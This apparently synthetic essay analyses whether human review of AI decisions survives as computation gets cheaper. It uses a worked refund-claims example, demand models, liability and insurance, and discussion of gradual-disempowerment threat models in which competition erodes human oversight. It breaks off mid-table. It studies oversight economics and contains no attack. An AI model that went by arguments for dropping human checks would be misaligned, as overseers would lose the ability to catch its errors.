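# Human review as a share of cost when AI decisions get cheaper

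## What the argument says, with a worked example

Human review is a safeguard in which a person checks an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Writers on AI policy often call this a "human in the loop". Most of its cost is the reviewer's time, and a reviewer needs about as long to read a case whether the AI's answer cost one dollar or one cent. People who make the cost-share argument claim that when review takes a fixed number of minutes per decision, its share of the total cost rises as AI gets cheaper, until competition removes the reviewer.

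Take a company that handles refund claims for online shops. An AI system approves or refuses each claim, and a clerk on $30 an hour checks every answer, spending three minutes on each. The machine cost, c, is what the AI's computation costs for one decision, in dollars. The review cost, r, is the reviewer's wage per minute, w, times the minutes spent on one decision, t. The clerk earns $0.50 a minute, so r = w × t = $0.50 × 3 = $1.50. The review share is the part of the total that pays for the check:

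review share = r / (c + r)

The table keeps the clerk's work the same and lets the machine cost fall by a factor of ten, twice. The prices are illustrative.

| Machine cost (c) | Review cost (r) | Total cost per claim | Review share | Total as a multiple of machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 | 50% | 2 |
| $0.15 | $1.50 | $1.65 | 91% | 11 |
| $0.015 | $1.50 | $1.515 | 99% | 101 |

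The review share is also the fraction of its costs that the company would save by doing without the clerk. That saving rises from half at the top of the table to nearly all at the bottom. Over the same range, a hundredfold fall in the price of computation cuts the total cost by only about half. Further progress in AI can't bring the total below $1.50 while the clerk still takes three minutes.

### Three claims in one

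The argument joins a piece of arithmetic to a claim about markets and a claim about outcomes. Only the arithmetic is certain.

If the review cost r stays constant while the machine cost c falls, the review share r / (c + r) moves towards 1. This is arithmetic, whatever the facts about firms or customers, so the argument depends on whether r stays constant. To hold the share at 50% while the machine cost falls to 1.5 cents, the company would need a check that also costs 1.5 cents, which buys 1.8 seconds of the clerk's time. A reviewer tool, meaning software that shortens the time a person needs to check a decision, could slow the rise in the share. To stop the rise, the tool would have to cut that time as fast as computation gets cheaper.

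The claim about markets is that a rival without a clerk will undercut a company that keeps one. Suppose two firms sell decisions from the same AI, and only one has a clerk review them. When the machine cost is 1.5 cents per decision, the firm with the clerk loses money at any price below about $1.52, while its rival covers its costs at two cents. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post on the extra costs of making AI systems behave as people intend, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggested that in a competitive market even a 10% cost at every use might be prohibitive, since customers can switch suppliers easily. If review could add no more than 10% to the machine cost, the clerk could spend 18 seconds on a claim when the machine cost is $1.50, and less than a fifth of a second when it is 1.5 cents.

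Leike's 10% is a judgment based on little data. He pointed out that the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety restrictions than OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and reached more users, but he cautioned that the products differed in other ways too. A percentage of the machine cost may also be the wrong measure. The gap between the two firms is $1.50 in every row of the table, and a shop that willingly paid that much for a checked decision on an $80 return when computation was expensive has the same reason to pay it when computation is cheap. Leike's post includes a similar calculation. If the computing for automated safety research costs 1% of what a new AI system costs to develop, an overhead of 1,000% raises that share only to 11%. Undercutting should therefore be strongest where the AI decision is most of what the customer buys, though its extent depends on the type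 of market.

Whether review then disappears depends on how much the check is worth, which the table doesn't show. The error rate, q, is the probability that an AI decision is wrong before anyone checks it. The detection probability, d, is the probability that a reviewer catches an error when there is one. The loss, L, is the harm in dollars from one uncaught error, and b is the fraction of that harm that the deciding firm bears. On average, a check saves the firm q × d × b × L. Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the clerk catches half of the errors, and an uncaught error costs $200, all borne by the firm. The check saves $2.00 and costs $1.50, so the firm gains by keeping the clerk. If the firm bears only half of the loss, the check saves it $1.00, so it gains by dropping her, even though each check still prevents an average of $2.00 of harm.

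That calculation doesn't include the machine cost. A firm that gains fifty cents from each check at the top of the table gains the same amount at the bottom, unless a rival that skips review takes its customers or the cheaper AI also makes fewer errors, leaving the clerk less to catch. Cheaper computation alone is therefore no reason to drop a check that was paying for itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the rising share but expect a different outcome. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a world with advanced AI in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and "a greater and greater proportion" of what people do at work is controlling AI. A review share of 99% fits that picture well, because checking would be the main work left for people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor present this world as their median outcome but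 give no probabilities. They also set aside "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived, so their forecast offers little guidance to a reader who expects systems that no person can usefully check.

### Where the argument comes from

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an older version of this argument. The essay opposes the proposal to keep AI safe by letting it only give advice while people approve and carry out every action. It starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Under this rule, as one step of a process gets faster, speeding it up further helps less and less, because the remaining steps take up most of the time. The essay's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, decisions can never become more than twice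 as fast, however good the program becomes. The same limit applies to cost in the first row of the refund table. The clerk accounts for half of the cost, so even a free machine could only halve the total.

From this the essayist concludes that "As the AI gets better, the gain from replacing the human increases greatly", perhaps by enough to justify an AI that is worse in many respects but cheaper or faster. That inference is safer for speed than for cost. A trader whose order arrives late may get nothing, although a customer who waits three more minutes for a refund loses very little. The dollar gain from replacing the refund clerk stays at $1.50 throughout.

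The essay also describes two pressures on human review that don't depend on its share of cost. One is volume. The essayist writes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and retain enough pilots to oversee its growing drone fleet, and that operational pressure was turning the pilots it had into rubber stamps. The other is that reviewers may stop improving decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human partner at first improved the program's play, but the essayist writes that by about 2007 the human's mistakes increasingly decided games. A reviewer who spoils more decisions than she corrects isn't worth hiring at any wage. The essayist also names some things that could hold back adoption, including regulation, the fear of rare disasters and the worry that many systems might fail in the same way at once. He expects these to slow or even stop adoption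 in places, but he expects the pressure to persist.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) attach much larger stakes to this sort of competition in *Position*, a conference paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. The term means a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, in contrast to scenarios in which AI seizes control abruptly. They claim that firms that keep strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage against firms that hand more of their decisions to AI. They don't model this claim, and they specify no wage, machine cost or market in which the two kinds of firm compete.

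Kulveit and colleagues argue that as machines become more competitive than people in almost every function, including decision-making, people in charge at every level will come under pressure to reduce human involvement. According to the lay summary of *Position*, those who give way will eventually displace those who resist. This selection can happen even if nobody prefers unchecked AI and no AI seeks power. The cost-share argument gives one mechanism for this displacement, but it is narrower than theirs, which also includes machines that outperform people outright.

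Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests largely because they could not run without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to listen to the people who earn them, but one funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens have representation. Companies that gain from replacing people could also use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion towards more replacement, which would make it hard to use the state to protect people's place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction or something comparable.

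The refund clerk catches errors, and the company's need for her also gives people like her some influence over it. The formula q × d × b × L covers the errors but not this influence. A firm could therefore be right to drop review by its own accounts, and even by its customers' accounts, and still contribute to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

One critic, in the admittedly rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that human oversight could disappear, since a person could compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible for them without any oversight. But the critic doubts that this would disempower everybody. People would still own the capital and receive the income from it, so power would concentrate in a small group of owners and officials, who could coordinate because they are few and who could regulate companies. The critic adds that handing decisions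 to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI reliably pursued human interests, given how flawed human decision-makers are. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens after human review ends, and much of it depends on whether the AI is trustworthy, which is what human review is meant to check.

Later work has modeled the argument formally. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), for example, the cost of automating work keeps falling, while human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall.

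### Oversight per decision and oversight per system

Kulveit and colleagues write about human oversight in general, but the refund table covers only oversight that a firm pays for on every decision. A firm can also pay for oversight once per system, for instance by testing the AI before launch or having an auditor examine its design. Suppose the refund company spends $30,000 on such testing. That comes to 30 cents a claim over 100,000 claims and 0.3 cents a claim over 10 million, while the clerk's checks cost $1.50 a claim at either volume. At 10 million claims and a machine cost of 1.5 cents a claim, testing makes up about a sixth of the combined cost of testing and computation. Greater volume shrinks that fraction further, so a firm that grows as AI gets cheaper may find per-system oversight easier to afford.

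Leike's post divides costs in the same way. A "performance tax" recurs at every use and is measured by the extra computation a safer model needs to match a less safe one. A "development tax" is the money and effort the developer spends while building the model. Leike guessed that the development work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. He noted that most of this work would have taken a similar effort for a model ten times larger or smaller. The clerk's three minutes are like a performance tax, except that the cost is in wages instead of computation.

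*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, puts the two kinds of cost into formulas. When a person reviews every one of N test runs at a cost of C_h each, the total is N × C_h. In the alternative, experts write the test scenarios and scoring rules once, at a cost of C_c; software then carries out each run for C_e, and people look only at a flagged fraction f of the runs, at C_r apiece. The total becomes:

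C_c + N × C_e + f × N × C_r

The paper gives C_h > C_e + f × C_r as the condition for the alternative to be cheaper. This guarantees a saving only in the long run, because the firm doesn't recover its fixed outlay until N exceeds C_c / (C_h − C_e − f × C_r). A firm with few cases may never reach that number. The formulas describe test runs, and a wrong refund does harm that a failed test does not. But the split between fixed and recurring costs also applies to refund decisions.

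The last term of the formula still grows with volume, because people still review individual decisions, though fewer of them. The coverage f is the fraction of decisions that a person examines, which was 100% in the refund example. If the company cut coverage to 5%, the average cost of review would fall from $1.50 to 7.5 cents a claim. At a machine cost of 1.5 cents, the review share would still be 83%, and one more tenfold fall in the price of computation would raise it to 98%.

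## Which market assumptions make firms drop review

A refund company that drops human review saves the clerk's $1.50 per claim, however cheap the AI becomes. Suppose two firms use the same AI, but only one has a clerk check each claim. As the AI's cost per claim falls from $1.50 to 15 cents to 1.5 cents, the firm with the clerk spends 2, then 11, then 101 times as much per claim as the other, but the difference stays at $1.50.

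Statements of the cost-share argument often don't specify whether the dollar saving or the percentage saving matters. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians on openparliament.ca, for example, the AI researcher David Krueger warned that AI needn't do a job better than a person "if it can do it much cheaper". Processing a claim without the clerk saves $1.50 at all three machine costs, but that is a 50% saving at the highest machine cost and a 99% saving at the lowest. Cheaper computation therefore gives buyers no new reason to leave the reviewed firm if they care about dollars, but a strong one if they care about percentages.

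The calculations below are original unless a source is cited. They apply textbook demand models to the refund figures, with illustrative prices.

### Three kinds of market

Suppose several firms with human review and several without compete until each charges its unit cost, and buyers place no value on the review itself. As the machine cost falls, the price with review drops from $3.00 to $1.65 to $1.515, and the price without it drops from $1.50 to $0.15 to $0.015.

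If buyers see the two firms' decisions as identical and look only at price, they all buy from the cheaper firm. Economists call this Bertrand competition. The firm that keeps human review sells nothing at $3.00 when its rival charges $1.50. It would also sell nothing if computation cost $150 and the two prices were $151.50 and $150. In this market, review ends once any firm sells decisions without it, so cheaper AI isn't the cause.

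Around 2000, the search engine Pricewatch listed computer-parts retailers from cheapest to most expensive. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, matched a year of the site's hourly prices with one retailer's sales records. For the lowest-quality memory modules, they estimated a demand elasticity of −20 or more, so a 1% price rise would reduce the seller's sales by roughly a fifth. Buyers couldn't search the site for a decent module with reasonable return terms, and sellers cut back on what the list didn't show. Some gave no warranty and charged a 20% fee on all returns. A price-ranked list of refund services would similarly not show whether a clerk checks the decisions, so a shop that chose from it would probably get unchecked ones.

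The retailer earned an average markup of about 12%, compared with the 3% to 6% that a simple rule based on the elasticity would predict. Its cheap modules drew in customers, some of whom then bought better ones. Suppliers could keep human review in the same way, by attracting customers with a low listed price and then offering review as an upgrade.

Not every Pricewatch buyer chose the cheapest seller. If relative sales followed a constant price elasticity of 20, the firm that kept review would sell 74% as much as its rival at a machine cost of $100, 6% as much at $10 and about a millionth as much at $1.50, because the clerk would add 1.5% to the price in the first case and 100% in the last. In a market driven almost entirely by price, cheaper AI could therefore lead firms to drop review after all.

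**Buyers who respond to dollars.** In a logit model, buyers have different tastes and don't all choose the cheapest seller. Each buyer compares a score for each seller, which is the seller's quality minus the price times a sensitivity, a, plus a random amount for that buyer's own preferences. If the two firms have equal quality, their relative sales are:

reviewed volume / unreviewed volume = e^(−a × price difference)

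At a price sensitivity of 1 per dollar, each extra dollar on one seller's price cuts its relative sales by 63%. The reviewed firm charges $1.50 more than its rival at every machine cost, so it always sells e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, times as much. This ratio is 0.05 at a sensitivity of 2 per dollar and 0.86 at 0.1 per dollar, and it doesn't change with the machine cost in either case.

*On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand* (2010) discusses the underlying property, an "invariance of uniform price shifts". Lowering every price by the same number of dollars leaves buyers' choices among sellers unchanged. If buyers can also decline to buy, lower prices attract more buyers and both firms grow. For example, if the average buyer values a decision at $2, the firm with human review serves 12% of potential buyers when the machine cost is $1.50 and 16% when it is 1.5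 cents, so cheaper AI increases the number of reviewed decisions.

The constant 0.22 is the ratio of the reviewed firm's sales to those of one rival. If cheap computation attracts ten unreviewed firms, the reviewed firm still sells 0.22 times as much as each of them, but its share of all sales falls from 18% to 2%. *A New Solution to Market Definition* (2019) calls logit the most used form of demand model and says its greatest weakness is how it treats substitutes. In practice, ten near-identical unreviewed firms would take customers mostly from one another, so the reviewed firm's share would probably fall less than this.

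**Buyers who respond to ratios.** In a model with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a given percentage difference in price has the same effect at any price level. The relative sales of the two firms are:

reviewed volume / unreviewed volume = (unreviewed price / reviewed price)^σ

The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution. With σ = 2, the reviewed firm sells 1/4 as much as its rival when its price is twice as high, 1/121 as much when its price is 11 times as high, and 1/10,201 as much when its price is 101 times as high. The cost-share argument depends on a market like this, where a firm's sales fall sharply as its relative price rises.

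The formulas in *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026) help explain why the fall is so steep. CES demand has the same form as logit demand, except that buyers weigh the logarithm of the price and then divide a budget by the price. At σ = 2 and a machine cost of 15 cents, buyers spend one dollar at the reviewed firm for every 11 they spend at its rival, and each of those dollars buys only 1/11 as many decisions, so the reviewed firm sells 1/121 as many decisions as its rival. *Aggregation and Closed-Form Results for Nonhomothetic CES Preferences* (2023) similarly derives the spending shares of a more general CES model from households that each choose a single good.

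| Machine cost | Ratio of unit costs | Lowest price wins | Response to dollars (a = 1) | Response to ratios (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 1/4 |
| $0.15 | 11 | 0 | 0.22 | 1/121 |
| $0.015 | 101 | 0 | 0.22 | 1/10,201 |

The last three columns give the reviewed firm's volume as a multiple of the unreviewed firm's.

### Which model fits real buyers

A shop that buys refund decisions has a fixed number of returns to process. If it handles 10 million a year, the reviewed service costs it $15 million more than the unreviewed one at all three machine costs. A purchasing manager who compares annual bills would respond to that dollar difference.

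Other buyers can turn a lower price into more decisions. Suppose a marketplace has $15,000 to check whether product photographs match their descriptions, and a clerk's review costs $1.50 a photograph. When computation also costs $1.50 a photograph, the budget covers 10,000 unreviewed checks or 5,000 reviewed ones. At 1.5 cents, it covers a million unreviewed checks or about 9,900 reviewed ones. Review now reduces the number of photographs the marketplace can check by 99%, so the ratio of review cost to computation cost matters to it. Screening, monitoring and mass production of text or images should resemble this market more than refunds do.

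Survey evidence suggests that people also respond to ratios when the number of purchases is fixed. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) records whether more than 2,000 people said they would drive ten minutes to save $10. For a $30 calculator 74% said yes, and for a $250 jacket 34% did. When the question was repeated in a later wave, the figures were 73% and 29%. The saving and the drive were the same for both items, so buyers who responded only to dollars would have given the same answer to both. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019) reviews other evidence that people think about savings as a proportion of the price. These are consumers answering hypothetical questions, though, and a company's purchasing department has more reason to compute the total.

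How a seller displays its prices may also matter. In *Does fare communication format matter?*, Wallimann, Sticher and Weibel (2026) surveyed 1,082 Swiss public transport passengers about journeys based on their own recent trips. They randomly assigned each passenger to see fares in francs, as differences in francs from the current fare, or as percentage differences. Overall, the format had no significant effect on price sensitivity. But on trips that cost less than the median fare of 11.93 francs, passengers who saw percentages were substantially more sensitive to price than the others. Since an AI decision may cost cents, a supplier that advertises "99% cheaper" could win more customers than one that advertises a $1.50 saving.

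Another of their results weakens that inference. Percentages raised price sensitivity when the gap between the two fares was small and lowered it when the gap was large, with the effect reversing at a discount of about 47%. All the discounts in the refund example are larger than that. Swiss rail fares also differ greatly from business software, and the passengers made hypothetical choices. The experiment is better evidence that buyers have no fixed tendency to respond to dollars or to ratios than it is of how a buyer of AI decisions would respond.

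### Other costs and markups

The ratio of 101 holds only if computation is the unreviewed firm's only cost. Real firms also pay for software, customer support and sales. For computer-vision systems, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the cost of running the model as small compared with the other costs. Suppose that both refund firms spend another 50 cents per claim on these. At a machine cost of 1.5 cents, their unit costs are $2.015 and $0.515, a ratio of 3.9. In the CES market, the reviewed firm's relative volume is then about 1/15, compared with 1/10,201 without the extra costs. However cheap computation becomes, the ratio can't rise above 4. The cost-share argument is therefore strongest for services that are almost pure computation, such as an AI model that a customer's software calls directly.

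Prices may also exceed costs. If every firm added a fixed percentage to its costs, as standard CES models predict, a 100% markup would turn the $1.50 difference in cost into a $3.00 difference in price. But Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, found that when the commodity cost of gasoline and several foods rose by a dollar a unit, the retail price rose by about a dollar, including at firms with larger margins. If the two refund firms priced this way, a $1.35 fall in the machine cost would lower both their prices by $1.35 and leave the gap at $1.50.

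Sangani studied costs that changed for all sellers in a market, and he leaves open whether a cost that only one firm bears, such as the cost of the clerk, affects prices the same way. Logit demand can also produce dollar-for-dollar price changes, but he found that standard versions of the model predict more variation between products than the data show. His evidence is against fixed percentage markups, but it does not clearly support logit demand.

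A firm without competitors also gains $1.50 a claim by dropping the clerk, and it can keep the money as profit. Competition matters most for a firm that would like to keep review even though it loses money on each check. A monopolist can cover that loss from its profits, which a firm whose price equals its cost doesn't have.

### When a check pays

So far the clerk has been only a cost, but her check also prevents harm. On average that harm is q × d × L, the error rate times the detection probability times the loss, and the firm saves only the fraction b that it would have borne. Review pays society as a whole when:

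q × d × L > r

It pays the firm when:

b × q × d × L > r

Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the clerk catches 70% of the errors, and an uncaught error costs $200, of which the firm bears 40%. Each check costs $1.50 and prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $200 = $2.80 of harm, so society gains $1.30. The firm avoids only 0.4 × $2.80 = $1.12 of that harm, so it saves 38 cents per claim by dismissing the clerk. The cost of running the AI doesn't affect either result. Catalini and colleagues use a similar test in their model, which also excludes the cost of computation: people can afford to verify a task only if the cost of verification is below a budget.

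The firm's best choice differs from society's when the error rate is between about 1.1% and 2.7%. Above that range, the firm keeps the clerk out of self-interest, and below it, the check costs more than the harm it prevents. A fall in the error rate can therefore end review even where everyone's losses count. Since newer AI systems are often both cheaper and more accurate, an observer could easily attribute the end of review to the lower price when the greater accuracy caused it. A firm needs data to show that errors are that rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends roughly 3 / q† audits that find no error, where q† is the highest error rate at which skipping review is acceptable. For a threshold of 1.07%, that is 280 audited claims without a mistake.

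The clerk may catch fewer than 70% of errors as they become rarer. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, warns that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI fails less often. If the clerk's detection rate fell to 35%, each check would prevent only $1.40 of harm even at a 2% error rate, and review would cost society more than it saved. A firm could also vary the minutes spent per claim with the error rate, as some formal models allow.

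### Liability, insurance and what buyers will pay

At b = 0.4, counting errors narrows the cost gap between the two firms to 38 cents a claim. The unreviewed firm expects to lose 0.4 × 0.02 × $200 = $1.60 a claim through errors. The reviewed firm lets through 30% as many errors, so it expects to lose 48 cents. Its total cost is c + $1.50 + $0.48, or c + $1.98, compared with c + $1.60 for the unreviewed firm.

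If the firms charge these full costs, logit buyers give the reviewed firm 0.68 times its rival's volume instead of 0.22. Charging full costs changes the CES market much more. There, the reviewed firm's relative volume falls only from 0.79 to 0.66 as the machine cost drops from $1.50 to 1.5 cents, and it never goes below 0.65 because the unreviewed firm's cost can't fall below $1.60. Where the lowest price wins, the reviewed firm still loses every customer because its price is 38 cents higher.

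*The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI may change companies, includes expected liability as well as computation in the marginal cost of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. For actions such as executing contracts or filing with regulators, the paper puts liability orders of magnitude above the cost of computing, so cheaper chips don't remove it. In the refund example, liability is about 100 times the lowest machine cost, so the ratio of 101 applies only to firms that pay almost nothing for their mistakes.

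Stricter liability raises b, the share of the loss the firm bears. Once b exceeds 54%, the reviewed firm is cheaper. At b = 1 its full cost is c + $2.70, against c + $4.00 for the unreviewed firm, and competition on price alone would drive the unreviewed firm out. A legal duty to review can forbid the unreviewed firm's service altogether. But a firm can't lose more than it owns, so a company with $1 million in assets that causes $10 million of harm bears at most a tenth of it, whatever the law provides.

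Insurance can strengthen or weaken a firm's reason to review. Suppose an insurer charges each firm its expected losses plus 35% for expenses and profit. The clerk cuts expected losses by $1.12, which saves the firm 1.35 × $1.12 = $1.51 in premiums, just enough to cover her cost. If the insurer can't tell which of the two firms has a clerk and charges both the same premium, she saves the firm nothing, and it has no financial reason to keep her.

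**A buyer's premium.** If the remaining 60% of the loss falls equally on the shop that buys the decisions and on shoppers, who take no part in the purchase, a check saves the shop 0.3 × $2.80 = 84 cents on average. A shop that knows this will pay up to 84 cents more for a reviewed decision, which is more than the 38-cent difference in the firms' full costs. The firm that keeps review would then win even where buyers choose strictly by value for money.

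To pay for human review, a buyer has to believe that it happens and that it works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) presents a formal model of penalty clauses and human oversight in which a buyer can't tell from an AI system's output whether the provider is able to oversee the system. The provider can certify that ability only by promising to pay when the outcome is bad, and it is uncertain how large a payment courts will enforce.

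In the refund example, the size of the promised compensation could determine whether the firm keeps review. If the firm promises the shop X dollars for every wrong decision, each check saves it a further q × d × X. At a 2% error rate, any promise above about $27 makes keeping the clerk cheaper than dismissing her. That is less than half of the $60 the shop loses from an error. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the promise has to exceed $348, nearly six times the shop's loss, and a court might refuse to enforce it on the grounds that it is a penalty. By the calculation above, review at that error rate also costs society more than it saves, but a shop that wanted a person involved for other reasons couldn't secure that through compensation alone.

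There is little evidence that buyers will pay for human involvement in itself. *Creative destruction* (2026) found no evidence of an intrinsic preference for human-made products in a market experiment where people stated what they would pay for games designed by AI or human producers. They would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the 0.8-cent drop could easily be chance. Designing games differs from checking refunds, and a bad game does little damage, but the result suggests that a premium for review has to come from the errors it prevents.

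The premium can even be negative. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) includes an experiment in which users chose between hypothetical subscription plans. On average, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, and $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. These reviewers weren't protecting users from the assistant's mistakes, so the amounts measure only the loss of privacy. Customers also lose some privacy when a clerk reads their medical refund claims.

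### How cheap AI can still reduce review

Although the saving from dropping review stays constant, cheap computation can lower the proportion of decisions that people check in two other ways.

**Decisions too small to review.** A reviewed claim costs at least $1.50, so nobody will buy a reviewed decision worth less than that. When computation also costs $1.50, nobody will buy an unreviewed decision of that value either, and the decision may not be made at all. When computation costs 1.5 cents, decisions worth between 1.5 cents and about $1.50 become worth making, but only without a clerk's review.

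Suppose the refund company has people check all one million of its claims each year, then adds nine million automatic decisions worth 20 cents each, such as whether to send a customer a reminder. The share of AI decisions with human review falls from 100% to 10%. That drop would look like evidence that competition is removing reviewers, even though nobody has lost a job and every claim is still checked.

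Some of these new decisions will do more harm than good. At a 2% error rate, a decision that is worth 20 cents and uses 1.5 cents of computation has a net benefit if an error costs less than $9.25. A firm that bears 40% of the loss will make the decision as long as an error costs less than about $23. For errors between those amounts, society would be better off without the decision, and a check wouldn't help because it would cost $1.50 and prevent at most 32 cents of harm. Liability is the better remedy in that range because it leads the firm not to make the decision.

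The $1.50 threshold is the cost of three minutes of a clerk's time. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can verify in seconds. A ten-second check at the clerk's wage costs about 8 cents, so firms could check most of the 20-cent decisions.

**Too few reviewers.** So far, the clerk's wage has been held at $30 an hour. Reviewing ten million claims at three minutes each takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working 2,000 hours a year. As computation gets cheaper, the price of a reviewed claim falls from $3.00 to about $1.52. If buyers keep spending the same total on reviewed claims, the volume nearly doubles, and so does the number of clerks needed. Firms in other industries may want to hire the same people.

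If the wage rises as a result, the review cost r rises too, and some checks cost the firm more than they save it. A firm that bears 80% of its losses saves $2.24 per check, so it keeps the clerk at $30 an hour but dismisses her once the wage passes $44.80. For society, the check is worth making until the wage reaches $56. Between $44.80 and $56, the firm drops a check that is still worth making, and this time cheap AI is the cause, because it created the demand for reviewers. Catalini and colleagues also expect that the wages of experienced verifiers could rise faster than their efficiency.

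Higher wages also allocate scarce reviewers. A bank whose errors cost $10,000 can outbid the refund company for the clerk, who prevents more harm by checking loans. The scarcity would be temporary if people could train quickly or if workers displaced by AI from other jobs could review its decisions. It would last longer where reviewers need years of experience, as in medicine or engineering.

### How fast a reviewer tool must improve

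The ratio of review cost to machine cost is w × t / c, where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time per review and c is the machine cost per decision. At a constant wage, a tool that speeds up review keeps the review share constant only if t falls by the same factor as c. When computation gets ten times cheaper, the clerk must finish in 18 seconds instead of three minutes to keep the share at 50%, and faster still if wages rise.

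A tool that fails this condition can still preserve review. Suppose computation falls from $1.50 to 15 cents and the tool halves the clerk's time to 90 seconds. Her check now costs 75 cents instead of $1.50, although review rises from 50% to 83% of the total cost (75 of 90 cents). Each check still saves $1.12 for the firm that bears 40% of its losses. That firm would have dismissed her before the tool arrived, because her check cost more than it saved. Now it gains 37 cents per check by keeping her.

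This assumes that the faster clerk catches as many errors as before, but review can still be worthwhile if she catches fewer. At 75 cents a check, review saves the firm money as long as she catches more than 47% of errors, whereas at $1.50 she would have had to catch 94%. If a tool halved her time but cut her detection rate to 40%, the check would cost more than it saved. If the tool itself runs on AI, its computing cost also belongs in r, though that part falls as AI gets cheaper.

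Buyers who respond to price ratios would still leave the reviewed firm. If it charges 90 cents and the unreviewed firm charges 15 cents, its relative volume in the CES market falls from 1/4 to 1/36, ignoring losses from errors. Without the tool, it would have fallen to 1/121. In the logit market, the reviewed firm's relative volume rises from 0.22 to 0.47.

Firms can also reduce review by spending more on computation. *From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, compares two systems using illustrative figures for the cost of running the AI and of a first human review. The system with the cheaper AI costs 11 cents an essay, and the one with the more expensive AI costs 7.5 cents because its scores need less review. The second system also needs people to score 8,000 essays for training, compared with 2,000 for the first. At $3.00 an essay, the extra scoring costs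 $18,000, which the savings repay after about 514,000 essays. As computation gets cheaper, firms will buy more of it per decision to save on reviewers, which slows the fall in c and reduces the number of decisions that people examine. That can be good for accuracy, provided the AI is making fewer errors and not just flagging fewer of them.

### The assumptions behind the cost-share argument

The dollar amounts in the table use the refund example. Unless a row changes a value, the error rate is 2%, the detection probability is 70%, the loss is $200 and the firm bears 40% of it.

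| Assumption | What happens when it is relaxed |
|---|---|
| Buyers respond to price ratios. | If they respond to dollars, the reviewed firm sells 0.22 times its rival's volume at every machine cost. If the lowest price always wins, it sells nothing at any machine cost. |
| Computation is the unreviewed firm's only cost. | With 50 cents of other costs per claim, the ratio of unit costs can't exceed 4, however cheap computation gets. |
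| Firms pay nothing for errors. | At b = 0.4 the reviewed firm's cost disadvantage shrinks from $1.50 to 38 cents. Above b = 0.54 it has a cost advantage. |
| Buyers place no value on review. | A shop that bears 30% of the loss, and trusts the check, will pay up to 84 cents more for it. Privacy concerns can make the premium negative. |
| Cheaper AI makes the same decisions as before. | It also makes new ones worth less than $1.50, all without review, so coverage falls even if no firm dismisses a reviewer. |
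| The reviewer's wage is constant. | Growing volume can raise it. Review stops paying society at $56 an hour, and stops paying a firm that bears 80% of its losses at $44.80. |
| Minutes per check are constant. | If they halve while computation gets ten times cheaper, the review share rises to 83% and the saving from dropping review falls to 75 cents. |
| The error rate is constant. | Below about 1.1%, the check costs more than the harm it prevents, even if the firm bears the whole loss. |
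| The reviewer's detection rate is constant. | If it falls to 35% as people grow less vigilant, each check prevents $1.40 of harm and no longer pays society. |
| A firm reviews every decision or none. | If a firm can identify the fifth of claims that contain four-fifths of the errors, a check on those saves it $4.48, and a check on the rest saves 28 cents. It reviews the risky fifth. |
| A check costs only the reviewer's time. | If customers also pay for the wait, the reviewed firm's disadvantage exceeds $1.50. |

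## Published economic models of scarce human checking

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described an economy in which each manufacturing worker produces more every year, while an hour of work in live music yields about as much as it always did. Employers in both compete for the same workers, so wages rise in both, and concerts get more expensive compared with cars. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The refund clerk is an example, because her work still takes three minutes while the computation gets cheaper.

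Baumol's argument explains why the review share rises. What happens to the clerk after that depends on how well buyers can do without her.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy as a collection of tasks, each done by machines or by people. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another in making a product, whereas in the previous section it described buyers choosing between two sellers. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 in their main estimates. When σ is below one, tasks are "weak links", meaning that even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite because the others limit it. Aghion, Jones and Jones had called the same feature a bottleneck in a 2019 model, in which growth could still explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

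In this type of model, the ratio of spending on two tasks is proportional to the ratio of their prices raised to the power 1 − σ. The table applies that rule to refunds, with computation and checking each starting at $1.50 a claim and one check per decision. Computation then becomes a hundred times cheaper while total spending stays the same.

| σ between computation and checking | Review share afterwards | Number of checks, compared with before | Checks per 100 AI decisions |
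|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1.98 times | 100 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1.82 times | 10 |
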